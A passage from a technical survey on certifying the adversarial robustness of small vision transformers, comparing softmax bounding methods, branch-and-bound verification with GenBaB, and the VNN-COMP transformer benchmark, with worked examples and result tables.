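On a wide interval, the tangent below each exponential touches the curve at l + 1, the furthest point the standard method allows, and reaches zero at the left end, l. The lower bound on the denominator then falls to 1, and the upper bound on the weight rises to 1, which every softmax weight already satisfies. In random tests with 16 scores, each allowed to vary by 1 in either direction, the average gap of the linear upper bound on a small weight was at least ten times that of the constant bound. When the scores could vary by only 0.2, the linear bound was tighter.

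### Curved bounds and their tangent planes

Wei and colleagues replace the straight lines with curves. An optimisation program can handle a curved lower bound if it bends upwards and a curved upper bound if it bends downwards, so a verifier can keep some steps inside softmax exact. They derive one pair of bounds from the exponentials and the reciprocal, and another from the logarithm of the weight. In the example, the logarithm ranges from −2.13 to −0.13 and the denominator from 1.14 to 8.39, so a straight line between the endpoints approximates the logarithm more closely.

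| Bounds on a weight that equals 0.5 | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Straight lines, one operation at a time | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curves from the exponentials and the reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curves from the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The paper proves that the curves are never looser than the straight lines, and that the upper curve from the logarithm is never looser than the one from the reciprocal. It proves the second claim for the lower curves only when there are two scores. There are exceptions with more scores.

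CROWN needs linear bounds, so Wei and colleagues also use the tangent plane to each curve at the centre of the score box. This still approximates the whole softmax only once, whereas the standard method approximates every step, so its errors build up.

They tested the planes on three MNIST models with one attention layer each, all trained on images perturbed by PGD. In each model, a fully connected layer first mixes all the pixels into 16, 144 or 256 numbers, which the model then reshapes into two or four tokens. No token stands for an image patch, so these are not quite vision transformers. The percentages below are shares of the first 500 test images. The last column uses the variant of the logarithm bounds that measures every score against the largest one.

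| Model and its accuracy | ε | Standard linear bounds | Planes from the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2 tokens, 89.2% | 4/256 | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| | 5/256 | 67.8% | 81.2% |
| | 6/256 | 61.2% | 76.4% |
| Medium, 4 tokens, 98.2% | 4/256 | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| | 5/256 | 30.0% | 71.6% |
| | 6/256 | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Large, 4 tokens, 99% | 4/256 | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| | 5/256 | 13.0% | 41.2% |
| | 6/256 | 1.6% | 11.6% |

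The small model makes the most mistakes on ordinary images, but at 6/256 it has more than six times as many certificates as the large one. The paper's text reports a total of 2,572 certificates for the planes in the last column, but the percentages in its table add up to 2,837 out of 4,500. This difference averages about six percentage points, which is smaller than the 23-point gap between the two columns. On a film-review classifier, the best of the new planes added at most 2.2 points, so softmax was evidently not the main source of looseness in the bounds there.

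### GaLileo

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposed another way to bound softmax in a single step. An attention weight rises with its own score and falls when any other score in the row rises, so its smallest value over the score box is at one corner and its largest is at the opposite corner. GaLileo's lower plane passes through the smallest value. In each direction, the plane's slope is the smaller of the weight's slope at that corner and its average slope along the edge of the box. The upper plane follows the same rule from the opposite corner. For n scores this takes 2n slopes, whereas extending the usual case-by-case method to all scores at once could require 3ⁿ cases.

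However, the formulas as printed do not always give valid bounds. Suppose the first score lies between 0 and 2 and the second between −2 and 0. The first weight is smallest, at 0.5, when both scores are 0. Moving either score to its other limit raises the weight to 0.881, an average slope of 0.19. The lower plane therefore rises by 0.38 along each edge and reaches 1.26 at the far corner, where the true weight is only 0.982. The published proof is wrong because it counts the combined increase from all the scores once for every score. A verifier that used these planes unchanged could certify an image as robust even though an attack can change its classification.

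Zhang and colleagues report certified radii up to about three times as large as those of the 2020 method on text classifiers, at similar speed. They also trained three vision transformers on MNIST and computed the average certified radius over 100 randomly chosen, correctly classified images. The average was 0.00068 with two layers, 0.000032 with three and 0.0000098 with four. The largest of these is about a sixth of one brightness step. The paper gives no radii from another verifier for these models, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found no public code for GaLileo, so an outsider can't easily check whether the program that produced the results has the same fault as the formulas.

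### The exact minimum over a score box

A verifier doesn't need separate limits on all the attention weights in a row. It needs a lower limit on one weighted sum of them, because the rest of the network determines how much attention to each token adds to the margin or takes away from it. *Vertex-Softmax*, a preprint from May 2026 by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, solves this problem exactly. For K tokens with fixed coefficients cⱼ, the task is to minimise

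F(s) = Σⱼ cⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

over all scores with lⱼ ≤ sⱼ ≤ uⱼ. F is a weighted average of the coefficients, in which token j has the weight yⱼ = exp(sⱼ).

The minimum always occurs at a corner of the box, where every score is at its lower or upper limit. To see why, fix all the scores except one. As a function of the remaining yᵢ, the average has the form

(cᵢyᵢ + A) / (yᵢ + D),

where A and D collect the terms from the other tokens. The derivative is (cᵢD − A)/(yᵢ + D)², and its sign does not depend on yᵢ. Raising yᵢ therefore pulls the average towards cᵢ all the way along the interval, and one of the two ends is at least as good as any point between them. Moving the scores to an end one after another leads to a corner without ever raising the average.

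This property of ratios has been known since the 1960s, but it doesn't make the search practical by itself, because a box for 16 tokens has 65,536 corners and a box for 49 tokens has about 560 trillion. The preprint's contribution is showing that only K + 1 of them matter. If ρ is the minimum, tokens with coefficients below ρ pull the average down and should have the highest possible scores, while tokens with coefficients above ρ pull it up and should have the lowest. If a coefficient equals ρ, the score makes no difference. When the coefficients are sorted from smallest to largest, the best corner therefore uses upper limits up to some position in the list and lower limits after it. ρ isn't known in advance, but the verifier can try all K + 1 positions. With running totals, the calculation takes time proportional to K log K.

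Take c = (−1, 0, 2), with all three scores between −0.5 and 0.5. The exponentials then lie between 0.607 and 1.649.

| Scores at the upper limit | Exponentials | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607, 0.607, 0.607 | 0.333 |
| First | 1.649, 0.607, 0.607 | −0.152 |
| First and second | 1.649, 1.649, 0.607 | −0.112 |
| All three | 1.649, 1.649, 1.649 | 0.333 |

The exact minimum is −0.152. Bounding each weight separately gives −0.576 + 2 × 0.155 = −0.265. The first weight reaches 0.576 only if the second score is low, and the third weight drops to 0.155 only if the second score is high, so no set of scores produces both. Requiring the weights to add up to one doesn't tighten this bound, because the second weight can be the remaining 0.269. The curves from the logarithm give a tighter bound of about −0.177. The planes that touch those curves at the centre of the box give the loosest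 bound, −0.303, but in a full verifier they also preserve some of the dependence on the pixels.

Vertex-Softmax gives the tightest lower bound that any sound method can get from the same coefficients and score limits. The bound is the minimum over the score box, which is reached at a corner. That corner is itself a permitted set of scores, so any higher bound would be false there. A tighter bound would need information that the score box leaves out.

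### From a row of scores to a certificate

The surrounding verifier, Vertex-CROWN, first uses CROWN to bound every score. Each coefficient cⱼ measures how much the value vector of token j contributes to the margin, given the layers that follow. The value vectors also change with the image, so Vertex-CROWN uses the lowest contribution each token can make, which is sound because attention weights are never negative. It then minimises each row of each head separately, adds up the minima and combines the total with a lower bound on everything outside attention.

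For models with nonlinear layers after attention, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also run CROWN directly on the whole network. For each rival class, they keep the higher of the two lower bounds on the margin, a combination they call the hybrid.

On randomly generated attention problems at ε = 0.02, with 600 trials per setting, Vertex-Softmax certified 18.0% of the problems with four tokens, compared with 12.8% for the logarithm bounds and 16.5% for a reimplementation of GaLileo. With eight tokens, Vertex-Softmax certified 5.3% and the logarithm bounds 2.3%. With 32 or more tokens, neither certified any problems, although Vertex-Softmax still gave tighter lower bounds on the margin. Vertex-Softmax ran between 2 and 24 times as fast as the logarithm bounds.

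### Attention models on MNIST

The simplest image models in the preprint apply attention to image patches and then use a linear classifier. Two versions distinguish zeros from ones, one with 16 patches of 7 × 7 pixels and the other with 49 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. A third has 16 patches and distinguishes all ten digits. The certified shares below refer only to correctly classified images.

| Model | Accuracy | Training runs × images | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
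|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones, 16 tokens | 99.2% | 3 × 1,000 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| | | | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| | | | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Zeros and ones, 49 tokens | 99.3% | 2 × 500 | 0.02 | 84.0% | 97.2% |
| | | | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 87.5% | 3 × 500 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| | | | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Replacing the softmax bound greatly improves certification for zeros and ones. At ε = 0.03, the certified share of the 16-token model almost quadruples, and at ε = 0.05 the average lower limit on the margin rises from −74.5 to −2.1. The improvement is large partly because separating zeros from ones is easy, with only one rival class. With ten digits, the proof must succeed against nine rival classes, and at ε = 0.02 it still does so for only 12.9% of the correctly classified images, which gives a certified accuracy of about 11% over all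 images.

The results vary considerably between training runs. For the 16-token model at 0.03, resampling the three runs gives an improvement of 39 to 67 percentage points. The 49-token model has only two runs, and the endpoints of its interval, 33 and 59 points, are probably just the improvements in those runs. These tables also omit accuracy under a PGD attack, so it is unclear how many of the uncertified images are vulnerable.

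The certificates come from ordinary floating-point runs, but the preprint also describes a version of the softmax step that rounds every result in the safe direction. This version produced no violations on 361 test boxes, though that check covers the softmax minimum and not the rounding in the surrounding CROWN calculations.

### Models with a full transformer block

The preprint's other image models are complete one-block vision transformers except that they have no normalisation. The table gives certified accuracy in the strict sense over 500 image evaluations, 100 for each of five training runs.

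| Dataset and model | Accuracy | ε | CROWN | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, token length 32, 4 heads | 70.8% | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| | | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| | | 0.03 | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, token length 16, 2 heads | 67.2% | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| Grey-scale CIFAR-10, token length 32, 4 heads | 34.6% | 0.005 | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| | | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The exact softmax minimum matters little at small radii. At ε = 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST, the hybrid raised the lower bound for only 31% of the correctly classified images; direct CROWN was already at least as good for the rest. At ε = 0.02, the hybrid raised the bound for 99.7% of them. It certified 70 of the 500 images at that radius, as many as Vertex-CROWN alone, while direct CROWN certified 28.

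The CIFAR-10 gain is small in absolute terms. The tighter bound raises the share of images certified as robust from 0.4% to 2.6%, or from 2 images to 13, in a sample where the model classified 188 correctly. This shows that the bound also helps on photographs, but a model that is right about a third of the time and has so few certificates is more useful for testing the bound than for classifying images.

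The smaller Fashion-MNIST model is slightly less accurate than the larger one but has almost twice the certified accuracy at ε = 0.02. The models in the 2023 paper followed the same pattern. For a comparable MNIST model with a full block and 74.9% accuracy, certified accuracy at ε = 0.02 rose from 10.2% to 14.3%, this time as a share of correctly classified images. That gain is much smaller than the 57 points for zeros and ones at ε = 0.03, partly because a better softmax bound doesn't help with the layers after attention.

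### Comparison with α-CROWN and branch-and-bound

CROWN with fixed slopes is a weak baseline, so Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compare Vertex-CROWN with α-CROWN and with branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into cases when the first proof fails. These comparisons use small synthetic attention blocks. They also run a test without branch-and-bound on a trained patch-attention model that has several heads, a residual connection and 99.8% accuracy. Percentages are the share of problems certified, and a dash means the preprint's summary gives no result for that combination.

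| Model | ε | CROWN | α-CROWN | Vertex-CROWN | Branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, d = 16 | 0.03 | – | 74.2% | 74.2% | – |
| 4 tokens, d = 16 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 tokens, d = 32 | 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| 6 tokens, d = 16 | 0.03 | – | 58.3% | 59.1% | – |
| Trained residual model | 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | 33.7% | – |
| Trained residual model | 0.05 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% | – |

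The two methods are practically tied on the easier synthetic problems, and Vertex-CROWN is ahead on the harder ones. But the rows with branch-and-bound results cover only 24 problems each, so the lead over α-CROWN at d = 16 and ε = 0.05 is three problems.

On the residual model at 0.03, α-CROWN is ahead by seven points. Its average lower bound on the margin is also higher, at −0.46 compared with −2.63. This is plausibly because α-CROWN adjusts its slopes across the entire network and so preserves more of the relationship between the attention output and the old token, which the residual connection adds back. At 0.05, the scores vary more, the loss from bounding softmax grows, and Vertex-CROWN is ahead.

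These results depend on the time limit of 600 seconds per problem, because branch-and-bound should eventually overtake every method that bounds the problem only once. In the two settings, 10 and 15 of the 24 branch-and-bound runs ended without a verdict, and two in each ended in an error. The runs averaged 268 and 395 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds per problem for α-CROWN and 0.03 to 0.07 seconds for Vertex-CROWN.

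The hybrid is slower on a full transformer block. On the MNIST version, it takes 1.13 seconds per image, more than ten times as long as direct CROWN at 0.11 seconds. Calculating the limits on scores, values and later layers takes roughly 90% of that time, while sorting and trying the candidate corners takes only about 0.0002 seconds. At this rate, all 10,000 MNIST test images would take a little over three hours for one model and radius, so running time alone doesn't explain the use of samples of a few hundred images.

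### What remains loose

Solving the softmax problem exactly still leaves several other gaps between the certified bound and the true worst case. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured these gaps on tiny artificial models with two-dimensional inputs, where a fine grid approximates the true worst case. With one row of attention at ε = 0.2, the certificate's lower bound was 0.205 too low. The value bounds accounted for 0.157 of this, and treating the scores as independent accounted for 0.048.

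The value bounds lose information because changing a pixel changes both a token's score and its value. Suppose a token can lower the margin only when its score is low, so that it receives little attention. Vertex-CROWN still combines the token's most harmful value with its highest score, even though there may be no image in the box that produces both.

In an example with two rows and a residual connection, the total gap was 0.379. Minimising the rows separately caused 0.151 of it, because each row may reach its minimum on a different image. A model with 16 tokens and four heads has 64 such rows. The other 0.228 came from the independent scores. In a third example, with a ReLU layer after attention, bounding that layer produced a gap of 0.625. The preprint lists value bounds and later layers as the main remaining sources of looseness, but the independent scores caused the larger share of the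 gap in the two-row example.

For the attention head with 16 tokens from the previous section, Vertex-Softmax would still return the score box's limit of 0.89 at ε = 8/255, not the 0.61 that follows from the shared query. A tighter softmax bound can't remove this difference, because the verifier loses precision when it turns the query-key products into separate intervals. Wei and colleagues left tighter convex bounds on these products to future work. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, a later paper by Huang, Wei and colleagues that shares several authors with the earlier one, proposes two adjustable families of linear bounds for the products.

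Ataei similarly concludes from theory that the hard part of certifying attention is the product of a varying query with the keys, and that softmax causes comparatively little difficulty. The error of interval bounds shrinks only in proportion to the radius. For example, suppose attention is over two tokens with identical keys. Their scores are always equal, so each receives a weight of exactly 0.5. A verifier that tracks only how far each score can move, up to w in either direction, must allow weights of roughly 0.5 ± w/2. Halving the radius ε halves both w and the error, but the true weights don't change at any radius, so the error never becomes small relative to the true change.

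Ataei's alternative keeps the products together in one larger optimisation problem, and its error shrinks with the square of the radius. It gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN on every attention head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Those tests covered one head at a time under changes to its normalised input tokens, which is a much narrower task than proving a class margin for an image.

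## Branch-and-bound on one- and two-layer vision transformers

All the linear bounds described so far loosen as the ranges of their inputs widen. Branch-and-bound narrows those ranges by dividing the problem into cases. The two-pixel network from the section on bound propagation shows how this helps. Its margin is

2·ReLU(z₁) − 3·ReLU(z₂) + 7,

with z₁ and z₂ both between −1 and 3. The best single linear bound puts the margin at 1.375 or more, while the true minimum is 2.5. Now divide the images in the box into those with z₂ ≤ 0 and those with z₂ ≥ 0. In the first case ReLU(z₂) is zero, so the margin is at least 7. In the second case ReLU(z₂) equals z₂ exactly, and with a slope of 0.75 for ReLU(z₁) the bound becomes 20.5 − 30x₂. Since x₂ is at most 0.6, the margin is at least 2.5, which is the true minimum. If the constant in the margin were 5 instead of 7, the single bound would be −0.625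 and the two cases together would give 0.5, so the split would turn a failed proof into a certificate.

ReLU suits branch-and-bound because it is linear on either side of zero. Products, exponentials and square roots stay curved however often a verifier divides their ranges. Most earlier branch-and-bound verifiers therefore handled only ReLU networks, and a few handled S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid. In the 2024 paper, which appeared at the TACAS conference in 2025, Shi and colleagues extended the method to general nonlinear operations and applied it to complete vision transformers. Their version, GenBaB, is now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN.

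### The steps of GenBaB

GenBaB starts with ordinary bound propagation, including the optimised slopes and planes of α-CROWN. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the image is certified without splitting. Otherwise, the verifier stores the lower and upper bounds it has computed for the network's intermediate values as the first entry in a pool of unresolved cases.

The verifier then repeats four steps:

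1. It takes a case from the pool.
2. It chooses one neuron, meaning here any single number that feeds a nonlinear operation, such as a coordinate of a query, an attention score or the input of a ReLU. It also chooses a point p within that neuron's range.
3. It creates two new cases, one with the neuron below p and one with the neuron above p, and calculates a new lower bound on the margin for each.
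4. It discards every new case whose bound is positive and returns the others to the pool.

When the pool is empty, every image in the box belongs to a case with a positive margin, and the proof is complete. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown". In practice, a graphics processor handles many cases at once while the rest of the pool stays in main memory.

*Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*, an earlier draft of the same work by Shi, Jin and colleagues, gives more detail on some of these steps. Its verifier always picks the case with the lowest bound. It adjusts the slopes and planes for up to 100 rounds in the initial calculation and up to 50 rounds for the new cases after a split.

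In a new case, the chosen neuron has a narrower range than in the parent case, so the operations that use it get tighter linear bounds. Images on the other side of p also no longer matter, so for the case z ≤ p, the verifier adds the term β(z − p), with β ≥ 0, to the lower bound on the margin. The term is zero or negative for every image in the case, so the bound stays valid. It is positive for images outside the case, which stops them from determining the minimum. The verifier adjusts β together with the slopes to make the final bound as high as possible.

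To save time, GenBaB does not recalculate the ranges of the other neurons after a split. For example, splitting a query coordinate tightens the planes for the query-key products, but the recorded range of the attention score stays the same. The exponential of that score therefore keeps its old upper and lower lines.

### Which neuron to split

Even a small model has many candidates for splitting. An attention layer with 16 tokens and four heads of length 8 has 1,536 query, key and value coordinates and 1,024 attention scores. Calculating the full bound for both halves of every candidate would take far longer than the split itself.

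GenBaB estimates the bounds with a shortcut. During the initial calculation, the verifier expresses the limits of each neuron z as linear functions of the pixels and saves them:

A̲·x + c̲ ≤ z ≤ A̅·x + c̅.

To score a possible split, the verifier recalculates only the linear bounds of the operations directly after z. Combined with the stored bounds for the rest of the network, these give margin ≥ a·z + b for each half. The verifier then replaces z with its saved lower limit if a is positive, or its saved upper limit if a is negative. These limits are already expressed in terms of the pixels, so it doesn't have to work back through the earlier layers. The estimate is the smallest value over the pixel box. In the draft, the verifier tries to find the neuron whose worse half has the highest bound, because both halves must succeed.

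A bad estimate wastes time on an unhelpful split, but the proof remains valid because the verifier still computes a sound bound for each half.

BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, stops the calculation one step before the chosen neuron and ignores the remaining linear term. In the draft, Shi and colleagues report that this term is negligible in ReLU networks but matters for other operations. They compared an adapted version of BaBSR with the shortcut on four vision transformers for CIFAR-10. BaBSR verified 13, 32, 20 and 22 filtered instances, and the shortcut verified 15, 34, 28 and 24. The shortcut verified only two more instances than BaBSR on three of the models and eight more on the other.

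### Where to split it

Take the product xy again, with x between 1 and 3 and y between 2 and 4. The vertical distance between the lower plane L₁ and the upper plane U₁ is

(u_y − l_y)(x − l_x) = 2(x − 1),

which grows from 0 at x = 1 to 4 at x = 3. Splitting x at 2 gives two rectangles, each with its own planes. The distance is now 2(x − 1) in the first and 2(x − 2) in the second, so it never exceeds 2. At x = 3 and y = 3, where the product is 9, the original planes allow anything from 7 to 11, and the new ones allow 8 to 10.

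GenBaB judges a split point by the total gap between the upper and lower linear bounds, added up over both halves. Shi and colleagues call this the tightness loss. For one input x with bounds L(x) and U(x) in each half, it is

∫ₗᵖ [U₁(x) − L₁(x)] dx + ∫ₚᵘ [U₂(x) − L₂(x)] dx,

where the subscripts here refer to the two halves. For products, the verifier integrates over both inputs. If a neuron feeds several operations, it adds up their losses.

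The table gives this loss for three operations. For the exponential, the upper bound is the line connecting the curve's endpoints, and the lower bound is the tangent at the midpoint. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the effect of a gap on the margin depends on the rest of the network.

| Operation | No split | Split in the middle | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z), z from −1 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 0, at z = 0 |
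| exp(s), s from 0 to 2 | 2.95 | 0.78 | 0.72, at s ≈ 1.16 |
| xy, x from 1 to 3, y from 2 to 4 | 8 | 4 | 4, at x = 2 |

When splitting one factor of a product, the middle of its range is always the best point, whatever the range of the other factor. For an exponential, the best point is towards the steeper end, although the middle is almost as good in this example. For a sine, the best point can be much further from the middle. For inputs from −2 to 3, the middle is 0.5, but the best point according to Shi and colleagues is 1.52.

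Searching for the best point at every split would be slow, so GenBaB does the search in advance. For each type of operation, it tries lower and upper limits between −5 and 5 and stores the best split point for each combination in a table. The limits are 0.01 apart for operations with one input and 0.1 apart for those with two. During verification, GenBaB looks up the closest stored range and uses its split point, or the middle of the current range if the table has no valid entry. The table for a vision transformer takes 746 seconds to compute on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, and GenBaB uses the same table for every image.

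Shi and colleagues tested this table's effect only on feedforward networks without attention. With the shortcut rule already in place, the table raised the number verified from 74 to 82 of 100 filtered instances for one network with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. On the sigmoid and tanh networks, it added at most one. The benefit for a vision transformer is probably small too, since products are its most common operations and the midpoint is already the best place to split them.

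GenBaB splits a neuron rather than the operation it feeds, so one split can reduce the gap in many operations at once. In a model with 16 tokens, each query coordinate is multiplied by the matching coordinate of all 16 keys. Splitting the query coordinate halves the total gap in all 16 products.

### The four CIFAR-10 models

Shi and colleagues trained four vision transformers, with one or two layers and three or six attention heads. ViT-2-3, for example, has two layers and three heads. All four appear to normalise with a variance, since their operations include squares and square roots, but Shi and colleagues do not name the type of normalisation in the paper. They also do not report the image patch size, token length or accuracy on unperturbed images for these models.

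PGD training ran for 100 epochs at ε = 1/255, with seven attack steps of size ε/4 per image. Verification used the same radius and the 300-second limit mentioned earlier.

The next table shows how many of the filtered instances each method verified. PGD attacks failed on all of them, so the PGD upper bound on the number verified is the total number of filtered instances.

| Model | Filtered instances | DeepT | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB |
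|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-1-3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 49 |
| ViT-1-6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 72 |
| ViT-2-3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 65 |
| ViT-2-6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 56 |

Across the four models, splitting raises the number of proofs from 22 to 242 out of 300. GenBaB leaves 58 instances undecided.

Checking verified counts against the PGD limit exposed a false proof in the earlier MNIST comparison, but it can't do so here because no verifier can prove more instances than the filtered set contains. These counts rely on the α,β-CROWN code being correct, and SoundnessBench later found bugs in it.

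### What the filter does to the comparison

The filter removes the images on which the weaker verifiers do best. A DeepT score of 0 out of 67 means that DeepT certified none of the images that plain CROWN had missed, not that it can't certify any image for that model. DeepT might have certified many of the discarded images, but nobody counted them. If the filter had used DeepT instead of CROWN, DeepT would have scored zero by construction and CROWN might have scored above zero.

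If α,β-CROWN certifies every image that plain CROWN does, the table shows that it certifies more images overall than DeepT. α,β-CROWN then certifies all the discarded images that plain CROWN certified, plus 1, 3, 11 and 7 more. DeepT certifies at most those same discarded images, plus 0, 1, 0 and 1 more. The size of the difference is unknown, because DeepT may have failed on many of the discarded images or on none.

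The percentages for different models aren't comparable either. GenBaB verifies 90% of the instances for ViT-2-3 and 73% for ViT-1-3, but this doesn't mean the deeper model is easier to verify. Plain CROWN tends to be looser on deeper models, so its filter may leave more images that a slightly better method can prove. Without splitting, optimising the slopes and planes verifies 18 of 141 instances for the two-layer models and only 4 of 159 for the one-layer models, which fits this explanation.

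The paper reports neither the number of images that entered the filter nor the number that CROWN certified, so readers cannot calculate certified accuracy over all test images. According to the draft, the filter ran on "the test set". If that means all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, CROWN and PGD had already settled all but 67 of them for ViT-1-3, and GenBaB's 49 proofs added 0.49 percentage points to certified accuracy. If the filter started with 1,000 images, the same proofs added 4.9 points. The limit of 100 instances per model does not explain the small sets, because all four models had fewer than 100 instances left after filtering.

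### Splitting only ReLUs

GenBaB can split any neuron that feeds a nonlinear operation. When Shi and colleagues ran the same verification but split only the inputs of ReLUs, GenBaB was almost as successful on these models.

| Model | Filtered instances | No splits | ReLU splits only | All splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-1-3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| ViT-1-6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| ViT-2-3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
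| ViT-2-6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

ReLU splits account for 213 of the 220 additional proofs. The other seven required splits in attention or normalisation, and the experiment does not separate the two. Two rules for choosing which ReLU to split, an existing one designed for ReLU networks and the new shortcut, gave the same four counts.

One reason is that a split at zero removes the gap of a ReLU, while a split in one factor of a product only halves the total gap. The gap is also spread over thousands of products, so halving it in 16 of them may hardly change the margin. Another reason is that GenBaB keeps the old ranges of all other neurons after a split. It therefore loses most of the benefit of splitting early in attention, which would otherwise narrow the ranges of the scores, then the exponentials and then the attention weights.

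The small radius also favours splitting ReLUs. When every range halves in width, the largest relaxation gap of a ReLU with an input range centred on zero also halves, but the largest gap of a product shrinks to a quarter. The gap of an exponential shrinks by roughly the same factor as a product's when the range is narrow. The remaining looseness at ε = 1/255 may therefore come mainly from ReLUs, and attention should account for more of it at larger radii. The small benefit of attention splits at 1/255 is thus weak evidence about their value at 8/255.

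The experiment also lacks a run that splits only attention operations. Such a run might prove many of the same images, because a proof needs only enough improvement somewhere in the network to lift the margin above zero. The results do show that, for these four models and a 300-second limit, attention splits add little once ReLU splits are available.

The draft used the same four sets of filtered instances and had the same results without splitting, but its general branch-and-bound verified only 15, 34, 28 and 24 instances, less than half of what ReLU splits alone later achieved. The draft divided ranges into equal parts, usually three for models without ReLU. If it also divided the ReLU inputs of the vision transformers equally, most of its splits would have missed zero and left a kink inside one of the parts. This could explain the lower counts, but Shi and colleagues do not test it, and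 other changes to the program may have contributed.

### Running time

Shi and colleagues avoid comparing average running times, because a verifier that proves only easy images looks fast. Their draft gives an example from a set of sigmoid networks on MNIST. On the images each method proved, the average was 1.78 seconds without splitting and 5.48 seconds with it. If every unproved image counts as the full 300 seconds, the order reverses, with averages of 96.2 seconds without splitting and 87.9 seconds with it.

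The GenBaB paper plots the number of proofs against the time allowed per image, with a plot for the vision transformers in the appendix. At the limit of 300 seconds per instance, branch-and-bound on all 300 filtered instances would take at most about 25 hours on one graphics processor. The 58 undecided instances would account for almost five of those hours if each used its full time. Memory is a smaller problem, because GenBaB keeps its pool of subproblems in ordinary memory and doesn't recalculate most ranges. The table of split points for operations with two inputs takes about 800 megabytes.

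### Attention models on MNIST and larger radii

In the appendix, Shi and colleagues also test GenBaB on the three MNIST attention models of Wei and colleagues, using 500 images without the CROWN filter. They give the radius as 0.02, which is probably rounded from 5/256 (about 0.0195), because their figures for the older method are identical to those Wei and colleagues published for 5/256. The table also includes the older results for standard linear bounds at 5/256, converted from percentages to numbers of images.

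| Method | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear bounds | 339 | 150 | 65 |
| Wei and colleagues' planes | 406 | 358 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN without splitting | 444 | 388 | 176 |
| GenBaB | 450 | 455 | 232 |
| PGD limit | 463 | 479 | 482 |

Without the filter, α,β-CROWN looks much stronger than it did on CIFAR-10. On the small model, optimising the linear bounds gives 105 more certificates than the standard bounds, and splitting adds only six. On the medium model, splitting adds 67. The large model is the only one on which Wei and colleagues' planes beat α,β-CROWN without splitting. GenBaB beats both there, but leaves 250 images undecided, more than it certifies. Branch-and-bound could also use tighter softmax bounds within each case, since its splitting steps work with any sound linear bounds. Shi and colleagues mention this but do not test it.

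These counts may not measure certified accuracy in the strict sense. For the small model, PGD failed on 463 of the 500 images, or 92.6%, but Wei and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.2%. Either these 500 images are easier than those used to measure accuracy, or the test checks only whether the predicted class stays the same, even if that class is wrong.

Shi and colleagues also tried radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but only with feedforward networks of four layers and 100 neurons per layer, not with the vision transformers. For the GeLU network, splitting raised the number of verified instances from 39 to 65 at 2/255, and from 34 to 35 at 8/255.

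## The vision transformer benchmark in the verification competition

VNN-COMP offers a more independent comparison than the experiments by Shi and colleagues, who chose the networks, images and rival methods themselves. In the competition, each team prepares its own verifier, and the organisers run them all on rented machines of equal cost. The competition added a vision transformer benchmark in 2023. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the α,β-CROWN team proposed it to encourage work on transformers and to test verifiers on more kinds of nonlinear operations. The comparison is not entirely neutral, because the same team chose the networks, designed the image filter and entered its own tool.

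### Two networks and 200 images

Both networks classify CIFAR-10 images and have roughly 70,000 parameters. Their names give the training method, the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the side length of an image patch.

| | PGD_2_3_16 | IBP_3_3_8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Size of an image patch | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Image patches per picture | 4 | 16 |
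| ε in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of the IBP term in training | 0 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on unperturbed images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The proposers trained both networks mainly on PGD-perturbed images. For the second, they also added a small term based on interval bounds. With one token per image patch, the first network computes 96 attention scores per image and the second computes 2,304, so a verifier has to bound far more products and exponentials in the second.

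The proposers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make verification easier. Batch normalisation uses a mean and variance that stay fixed after training, so a verifier can treat it as another linear step. These networks do not have the squares and square roots found in the four models from the previous section.

Verification uses ε = 1/255 for both networks. The proposers filtered the CIFAR-10 test set with a PGD attack and a plain CROWN-like method, much as Shi and colleagues did for their four models. The attack ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The proposers then randomly kept 100 of the remaining images for each network.

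A verifier has 100 seconds per instance, a third of what Shi and colleagues allowed. The competition limits each benchmark to six hours, and 200 instances of 100 seconds take up to 5.6 hours. A 300-second limit would allow only 72 instances.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

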